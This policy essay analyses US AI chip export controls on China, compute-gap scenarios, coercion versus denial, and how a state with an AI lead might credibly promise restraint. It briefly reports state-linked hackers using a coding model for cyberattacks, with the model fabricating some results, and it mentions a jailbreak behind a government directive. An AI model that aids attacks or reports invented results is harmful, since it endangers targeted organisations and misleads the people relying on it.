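The more fundamental objection is that export controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to use worse ones, but once it can't, Huawei gains customers and money for research. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long made this argument and would rather keep China dependent on American technology. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry regardless of the controls, and it has been discouraging Chinese companies from buying American chips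 even when Washington allows it.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how the compute gap would change under two American policies. The gap is the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

In the first scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent compute from large American cloud companies. The gap in compute peaks at 7:1 in 2027 and then narrows. In the second, Washington enforces its limits on rentals, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 chips. The gap doubles from 6:1 to 12:1 in 2027. After that, it depends heavily on how fast China's own chip production grows. The figures in brackets, calculated from Rhodium's ratios, give China's compute in 2030 for every 100 units in the United States.

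| American policy | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American companies | 5 to 1 (20) | 3 to 1 (33) |
| Strict controls | 17 to 1 (6) | 5 to 1 (20) |

On these figures, looser American policy adds 13 or 14 units to China's total, and so does fast growth in Chinese production. If Huang is right that strict controls are what makes Chinese production take off, China would have 20 units in 2030, the same as under the looser policy with slow production. If its production would have grown quickly anyway, strict controls would leave it with 20 units instead of 33. The self-reliance effect could therefore cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030, but it could not leave China with more units than it would have had under the looser policy.

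That result rests on rounded ratios and on scenarios that stop in 2030, when a successful Chinese chip industry would probably still be growing. The scenarios also assume that Washington can enforce its rules, which it has struggled to do. China would have 20 units under either policy, but it would own nearly all of them under strict controls. Under the looser policy, it would rent many from American companies, and Washington could threaten to withdraw them.

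Much of the disagreement is about timing. Some people, including leaders at Anthropic, expect AI systems to take over most of the work of building their successors within a short period, and think the country ahead at that point could gain a decisive lead. They care most about the gap in 2027, which strict controls would double. Huang and others expect slower change, so they care more about who dominates the chip market in the 2030s. Rhodium thinks neither policy will win outright, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and Trump's advisers disagree.

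### Denial, coercion or safety regulation?

A state uses denial to keep a rival weaker, and coercion to get a demand met by threatening or imposing a loss. Safety regulation restricts a product because it could do harm, and should end once the problem is fixed. By these definitions, most American AI measures are mainly denial, but few are only that.

| Measure | Main type | Other motives or effects |
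|---|---|---|
| Chip controls of 2022 to 2024 | Denial | Washington can offer to relax them in trade talks |
| Three tiers, January 2025 | Denial of frontier compute to China | Kept frontier training in friendly countries |
| Licensed sales, January 2026 | Partial relaxation of denial | Revenue, leverage from dependence |
| Rental rule, November 2026 | Denial | Puts pressure on data centres in third countries |
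| MATCH Act (a bill) | Denial towards China | Coercion of the Netherlands and Japan |
| Directive on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Safety regulation | Denial to foreign intelligence services |

The MATCH Act is the clearest mixture of denial and conditional threat. It makes no demand on China, which could not get the chipmaking machines by changing its behaviour. The Netherlands and Japan, however, would face a conditional threat with a deadline, much like the countries that Washington threatened with tariffs for selling oil to Cuba. The November rule similarly requires data-centre operators in Malaysia to get a licence for their large Chinese customers or risk losing access to American chips.

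Licensed sales are the hardest to classify. A government that sells a rival slightly older chips denies it less technology, but can later threaten to stop the sales. BIS reviews each application separately, so it could slow or refuse licences during a dispute without announcing a new policy. Chinese officials used their rare earth licences this way in 2025.

Denial can also look more hostile to its target than coercion does, because no concession will end it. *The Age of Strategic Exclusion* (Gill-Tiney 2026) examines disputes involving rising powers from 1816 to 2010 and finds that attempts to shut other major powers out of a smaller state or territory raised the probability of violent conflict between major powers by 12.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 4.7%. Rivals feared the precedent more than the immediate loss. The study covers territory, so it is only suggestive about chips,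 but Beijing may similarly treat each new control as a sign of what Washington will withhold next. Gill-Tiney thinks exclusion is justified when access would materially strengthen a rival's military, and recommends that exclusion be carefully limited. Advanced AI chips have military and civilian uses, so that test does not settle how far the controls should go.

The June directive looks most like safety regulation, because it followed a report of a specific weakness and ended after Anthropic dealt with it. But restricting access by nationality doesn't fit that purpose well, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The reference to Chinese and Russian intelligence services suggests instead that the aim was to deny rivals access. The order was not economic coercion of other states, because Washington demanded nothing from them, though it did put pressure on Anthropic,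 which got its product back after agreeing to closer cooperation. Foreign customers lost access whatever the motive, and a later administration could use the same kind of letter to back a demand on their governments.

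## What does this imply for restraint in the use of an AI lead?

The June directive made no demand on foreign governments, but a later one could. A taboo like the one on nuclear weapons is unlikely to prevent this. The argument has three premises:

- Restraint in using nuclear weapons has rested partly on a threshold that everybody recognizes.
- Economic coercion has no such threshold.
- A state with a lead in AI will use it against other states mainly by economic means, such as withholding chips, compute or models.

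If all three are true, nuclear restraint gives little reason to expect similar restraint with AI. This conclusion is only probable, because a taboo might form without a clear threshold. However, the campaigns against gas and landmines suggest that a clear threshold helps a good deal.

### Threshold or deterrence

One objection to the first premise is that deterrence, rather than a taboo, explains nuclear restraint. If deterrence explains every case, there is even less reason to expect a taboo on using an AI lead, because even nuclear weapons never had an effective one. Restraint would then have to come from deterrence too. A country would be safe from an AI leader only if it could hurt the leader in return, and most countries cannot.

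The wars in Korea and Vietnam suggest that deterrence alone does not explain why the United States held back from using nuclear weapons, and T. V. Paul's idea of a tradition of non-use fits those cases fairly well. But a tradition needs a long record of restraint, and AI has none. Washington has restricted chip exports since 2022, and it ordered restrictions on Fable 5 within days of the model's release.

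### The sudden loss of a model

Most economic pressure has no clear threshold, but switching off a model comes close to having one. In June 2026, companies that used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on the developer. Some had built the models into their daily work, and that work stopped mid-task. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the directive behind the cutoff as closing a chokepoint, and they think the scramble for other suppliers that followed fits the prediction of Farrell and Newman's theory.

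The second premise is therefore too sweeping. A rule against switching off models that foreigners already rely on would be about as clear as a rule against disconnecting a country's banks from SWIFT. But Iran's banks have lost access to SWIFT twice, so a clear line is not enough to create a taboo.

A government can also achieve much of the same effect without abruptly cutting off access. It could make foreigners wait six months for each new model, limit how much they use it, or sell them only a weaker version. Woodward and Rogoyski relay reports that other leading developers have accepted the government's right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. A bank in Lisbon that never received approval could not identify a day when it lost access.

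Access can also become part of a larger bargain. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether such a deal is coercive, just as they do with many trade deals.

### Military and cyber power

The third premise may hold less well in the future than it does now. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. If only one country had such AI, it might design new weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks or run unusually persuasive influence campaigns. Some writers think that country could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every field indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt this is possible, partly because the country would also have to protect itself from nuclear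 retaliation.

Hacking is the nearest of these uses. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding model to attack about thirty organizations. The model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, though it also made up results that the hackers had to check. By July 2026 the strongest closed models could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six or seven attempts out of ten, while the open-weight Kimi K3 completed it once. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, told Tom Reed in an interview that the effect of today's cyber abilities alone is somewhat limited. He worries more about what a government could do with a few months' "lead time on all the secrets of the world".

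Even if the lead becomes mainly military, a taboo on using it seems unlikely. A missile designed by AI looks the same as one designed by engineers. Invading a neighbour with AI-designed drones would break the ban on force, just as invading with tanks would, but that ban has been a much weaker restraint than the nuclear taboo. Hacking, like economic pressure, varies widely in severity, from routine spying to shutting down a power grid. The victim of a hack often cannot prove who did it.

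### If the leader no longer needs imports

China's retaliation restrained Washington in 2025 because American factories needed Chinese magnets. That restraint could weaken if AI helped the United States make or replace what it now imports, and the cost formula for lost suppliers gives a rough idea of how much. When the ease of substitution is 2, losing suppliers with a share s of the market multiplies the cost of an input by 1 / (1 − s). The figures in this table are illustrative.

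| Share a rival can withhold | Cost multiple | Extra cost on $1 billion of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | $9 billion |
| 0.5 | 2 | $1 billion |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | $0.25 billion |

If the share fell from 0.9 to 0.2, the cost of the rival's retaliation would fall from 10 times the normal price to 1.25 times. A fall to just 0.5 would remove almost nine tenths of the extra cost. A leader could therefore stop fearing retaliation well before it became self-sufficient. Other countries might still depend on its chips and models, so it could threaten them at little risk to itself.

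However, the calculation applies to one input at a time. A country that replaced 95 of its 100 critical imports would still be exposed to the sellers of the other five if its factories could not run without them.

A more extreme possibility is that the leader's economy outgrows everyone else's. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* sets out the argument that if AI and robots make output grow faster as an economy gets bigger, the largest country pulls further ahead each year and might eventually produce nearly everything. The essay's first objection is that countries trade, so the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of a country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it.

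But the example assumes that every country gets the technology at the same time. A leader could slow the larger bloc down by withholding its chips and models from the rest of the world, and this could decide the outcome.

An embargo on the leader might still work. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought that even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. An embargo's success depends on how many factories and how much raw material a country needs to start an economy run by robots.

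China is strongest in the physical side of AI. Goujon and colleagues point out that it dominates the materials, magnets and batteries that go into industrial robots, humanoid robots and self-driving vehicles. An AI leader would need many of those machines to replace its imports, so it might depend on China more during the transition than it does now. AI may speed up the design of substitutes, but opening mines and building refineries will still take time. Chinese retaliation will probably keep some force at least until that work is done.

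America's allies also hold inputs the United States needs, such as ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to oppose cut-offs. But the June directive shows that the government can overrule them.

### What open-weight models add

Open-weight models reduce what a country loses when the leader cuts it off, because a copy stored at home keeps working whatever the US or Chinese government decides. They do not give the country a way to hurt the leader.

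A country that has a copy of Kimi K3 still needs its own data centre or a provider it trusts, because Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 specialized chips. Future models may also stay closed. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing could restrict them, for example if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

Washington may also restrict Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that the US government was considering limits on them, a group writing for 179 founders and companies asked it to regulate risky uses instead of publication. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. If the United States controlled both its own closed models and its allies' use of Chinese ones, an ally's main supply and its fallback would depend on the same government.

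The history of encryption controls suggests that AI would spread despite such limits. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, but the knowledge spread through publications and free software, and by 2000 the government had largely given up. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that a control that slowly fails can still do harm, since a country that loses access for a year or two while AI improves quickly may fall far behind.

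### Can a leader make a believable promise?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call this strategy of reassurance "restraint", a narrower meaning than simply not using coercive power. They recommend it for the United States' own safety, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to be trampled might attack first.

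One method is tying hands, which means arranging to face a penalty for breaking a promise. A president might pledge publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and foreign governments would punish a breach. In Patell and Guest's model, a state that wants to dominate gains V if it uses its advantage, but loses m if it had promised not to. It keeps its promise only if m is at least V.

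Spending money in advance does not help. If the state pays m at the start whatever it does later, it ends up with V − m if it dominates and −m if it does not, so it still prefers to dominate. A state with bad intentions would gladly pay as much as a well-meaning one, because the payment gives it time to gain the advantage.

Patell and Guest identify two reasons AI makes promises harder to believe. The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to matter today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state might hardly need those dealings. The type shift problem is that intentions change. Voters may elect a different president, and the same president may want more once dominance is within reach.

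The United States could make a stronger commitment by putting something valuable in another country's hands. It could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. The chips would have to be valuable enough for their loss to deter Washington, though, and a state that strong might take them back by force.

The strongest commitments are foreclosure guarantees, Patell and Guest's term for commitments that make trampling impossible rather than just disadvantageous. The United States might build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when the government asks. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to believe that the known systems lacked these abilities and that Washington was not hiding others that had them. Even a harmless system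 might help to invent a weapon or build a successor without the safeguards.

Patell and Guest conclude that no promise is likely to reassure a rival that is certain both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. Promises have a better chance when the rival is unsure of either point, because they then only have to make war look like the worse option.

### Promises about smaller threats

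Much of this reasoning applies to ordinary economic pressure, where the prize is smaller. Suppose that a government could gain $5 billion in trade concessions by cutting off an ally's AI access, and that the penalty for doing so would be $20 billion in lost business and retaliatory tariffs. If p is the chance that other countries notice the breach and agree to punish it, the government keeps its promise as long as

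p × 20 ≥ 5,

so p must be at least 25%. The figures are invented, but they show why a modest promise may be easier to keep than a promise never to dominate the world. A government that is only somewhat ahead in AI also still needs customers and allies, so the power shift problem is milder.

The difficulty is in recognising when a state has used economic coercion. Everyone would notice an invasion, but governments could argue for months over whether a delayed licence was punishment or routine paperwork.

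The type shift problem fully applies to an AI lead. Washington has repeatedly changed course on AI exports since January 2025, so foreign governments cannot safely assume that the current rules will last five years.

Washington's motive for reassuring China does not apply to most countries. China could start a war or stop selling magnets to the United States, but Malaysia can do little to make Washington promise restraint.

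American domestic politics may not help people in other countries. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* observes that most protections against losing power or income to AI, such as votes and redistribution through taxes, are available only to Americans. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States appeared to benefit.

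For a country that fears losing access to a model, running its own copy is the nearest equivalent of a foreclosure guarantee. Washington cannot switch that copy off, but it also could not withdraw it for a good reason, such as a newly discovered danger. Each extra copy is also another target for thieves.

### Slower at home, stricter abroad

Some of the people who most want AI development to slow down in the United States also want the tightest controls on China. Rhodium Group explains that if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to justify limits on the pace of development, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

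Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds roughly this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and that companies could gain this time without giving up the American lead. He wanted democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, but warned that compliance would be hard to verify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He opposes a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic partly credits export controls for the democracies' lead in compute.

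Suppose the United States is 12 months of full-speed work ahead of China and then halves its pace. If China continues at full speed, it gains half a month of work on the United States every month and catches up in 24 months. If controls slow China by a quarter, it gains only a quarter of a month every month and catches up in 48 months, which doubles the time available.

Besides imposing new controls, the US might be able to slow Chinese AI progress by slowing its own. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that this would work because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. The effect would be largest if Chinese developers rely heavily on copying, and nobody knows exactly how much they do.

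Lifland (2026), a member of the same group, disagrees with Amodei about the order of steps. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that Washington was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. In his view, the United States should resume research and try to hold China back only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts have proposed a deal modelled on nuclear arms control, in which both sides accept limits and inspections.

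Other critics reject the premise that the United States should keep China away from American technology. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told a Senate committee on 3 December that the United States is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. He accepts an American lead, and thinks the country should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than anyone else. He and Amodei disagree about whether the United States should keep Chinese dependence on American chips as an advantage or end it because it is dangerous.

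The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is more suspicious of the safety argument. By its account, American officials worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general, but later focused on China. Helping American companies lead and holding China back became two parts of one policy. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell them chips, so each side's position also matches its commercial interests, though that does not make either side wrong.

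The strongest argument for controls is that China would have little reason to accept a slowdown if it could catch up while the United States waited. But if China signed a deal under strict controls, it would be agreeing to stay behind, perhaps permanently, which is the strongest argument against them. Washington could use the controls to bargain, offering to relax some of them in return for limits that both sides could verify. This would be harder if Congress had written the bans into law.

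Both camps have reason to want better enforcement. Rhodium thinks no American policy will be coherent until Washington stops chip smuggling and unregulated rentals. A slowdown agreement would also need better enforcement, because inspectors could not verify limits on compute without knowing roughly where the chips were.

### Rules that others could enforce

A penalty restrains a government only if others can see a breach and respond to it. This table applies that test to four possible arrangements.

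| Arrangement | Could outsiders see a breach? | Could they respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a cut-off | Yes, almost to the minute | Perhaps, with tariffs or by changing suppliers |
| Guaranteed access for hospitals and cyber defence | Yes, if these users had registered | Perhaps, and a hospital's case would attract sympathy |
| Neutral infrastructure | A cut-off, yes; a weaker service only through tests | Hardly, unless the United States and China agreed to the rule |
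| Pooled regional capacity | This works without a promise | Members could keep using what they had installed |

Woodward and Rogoyski want what they call dependent states, meaning every country except the United States and China, to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, consultation before a cut-off, remedies, and exemptions for allies. Customers should also ask for notice periods in their contracts. But a contract is little use against a government order, which the developer has to obey, so the promise has to come from the government.

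A notice rule would need an exception for emergencies, since officials may have good reason to withdraw a dangerous model within hours. The US government would surely have claimed that exception in June. A better rule might let a government act immediately but require it to publish its reasons within a week and consult affected allies if the restriction lasted longer than a month. In June, this rule would at least have required Commerce to explain the danger it saw.

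Guaranteed access would draw on the exemptions and independent oversight in Millar and Tilahun's proposed convention on sanctions. Woodward and Rogoyski want developers to be able to keep serving allied cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and emergency response teams even when they suspend access for everyone else. Developers would have to identify these users in advance, or the exemption might not work in practice.

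Developers might also overcomply, as banks do with sanctions, and stop serving a foreign hospital to be safe. Requiring them to continue the service would work better than only permitting it.

Cyber defence is a harder case than hospitals, because a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Washington would probably limit such access to agencies it trusted. The benefit is also partly in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic weaknesses such as unpatched software. Woodward and Rogoyski think a poor country would almost certainly get more protection from fixing those weaknesses than from training its own model.

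Neutral infrastructure is the most ambitious idea. Some scholars already argue that states should not interfere with the shared core of the internet. This principle is difficult to extend to AI models, because a company must be able to change or withdraw its own product. A narrower rule might protect only data centres, so that a foreign customer could keep running software it lawfully held. A supplier might also quietly give some countries worse service. Testers could detect this by running the same tasks on a model from several places and comparing the results. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national programme for testing models and training staff would cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

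An automatic penalty could make punishment more likely. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Dependent states could similarly agree in advance that a cut-off without notice would trigger a tax on cloud services from the country responsible. This would avoid the kind of vote that makes the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument hard to use. Automatic penalties suit notice rules best, because governments would dispute almost any other trigger.

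### Capacity that needs no promise

Countries can protect themselves without relying on anyone's promise of restraint by running some AI of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski think nearly all countries should give up on training frontier models because it costs too much and gets more expensive every year. Instead, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a country could run existing models in a domestic data centre for its government and essential services. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million.

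They advise organizations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. Organizations should store the reserve model locally and regularly practise switching to it. A withdrawal like the one in June would then limit an organization's work but not stop it. The American government took a similar approach in a June 2026 memorandum, which told its national security agencies to use models from a range of suppliers and to keep control of their own systems.

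Small countries can share the cost of AI computing. The European Union plans four or five large data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each, and the United Arab Emirates has paid for a supercomputer in India. But the chips in both projects come from abroad. About 70% of the national AI projects in one international index have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. National projects are also small compared with those of the leaders. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

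Even so, installed chips and stored models limit what a threat can achieve. A government could refuse to sell more chips, but the existing ones would keep working for years, giving the target time to negotiate or find another supplier.

The best time to obtain such capacity is probably before the leader gets much further ahead. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* advises democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to bargain with the United States while it needs their help to stay ahead of China. Their bargaining power lasts only while the race is close and their technology is hard to replace. Because of the power shift problem, they would do better to ask for chips and stored models now than for promises about the future.
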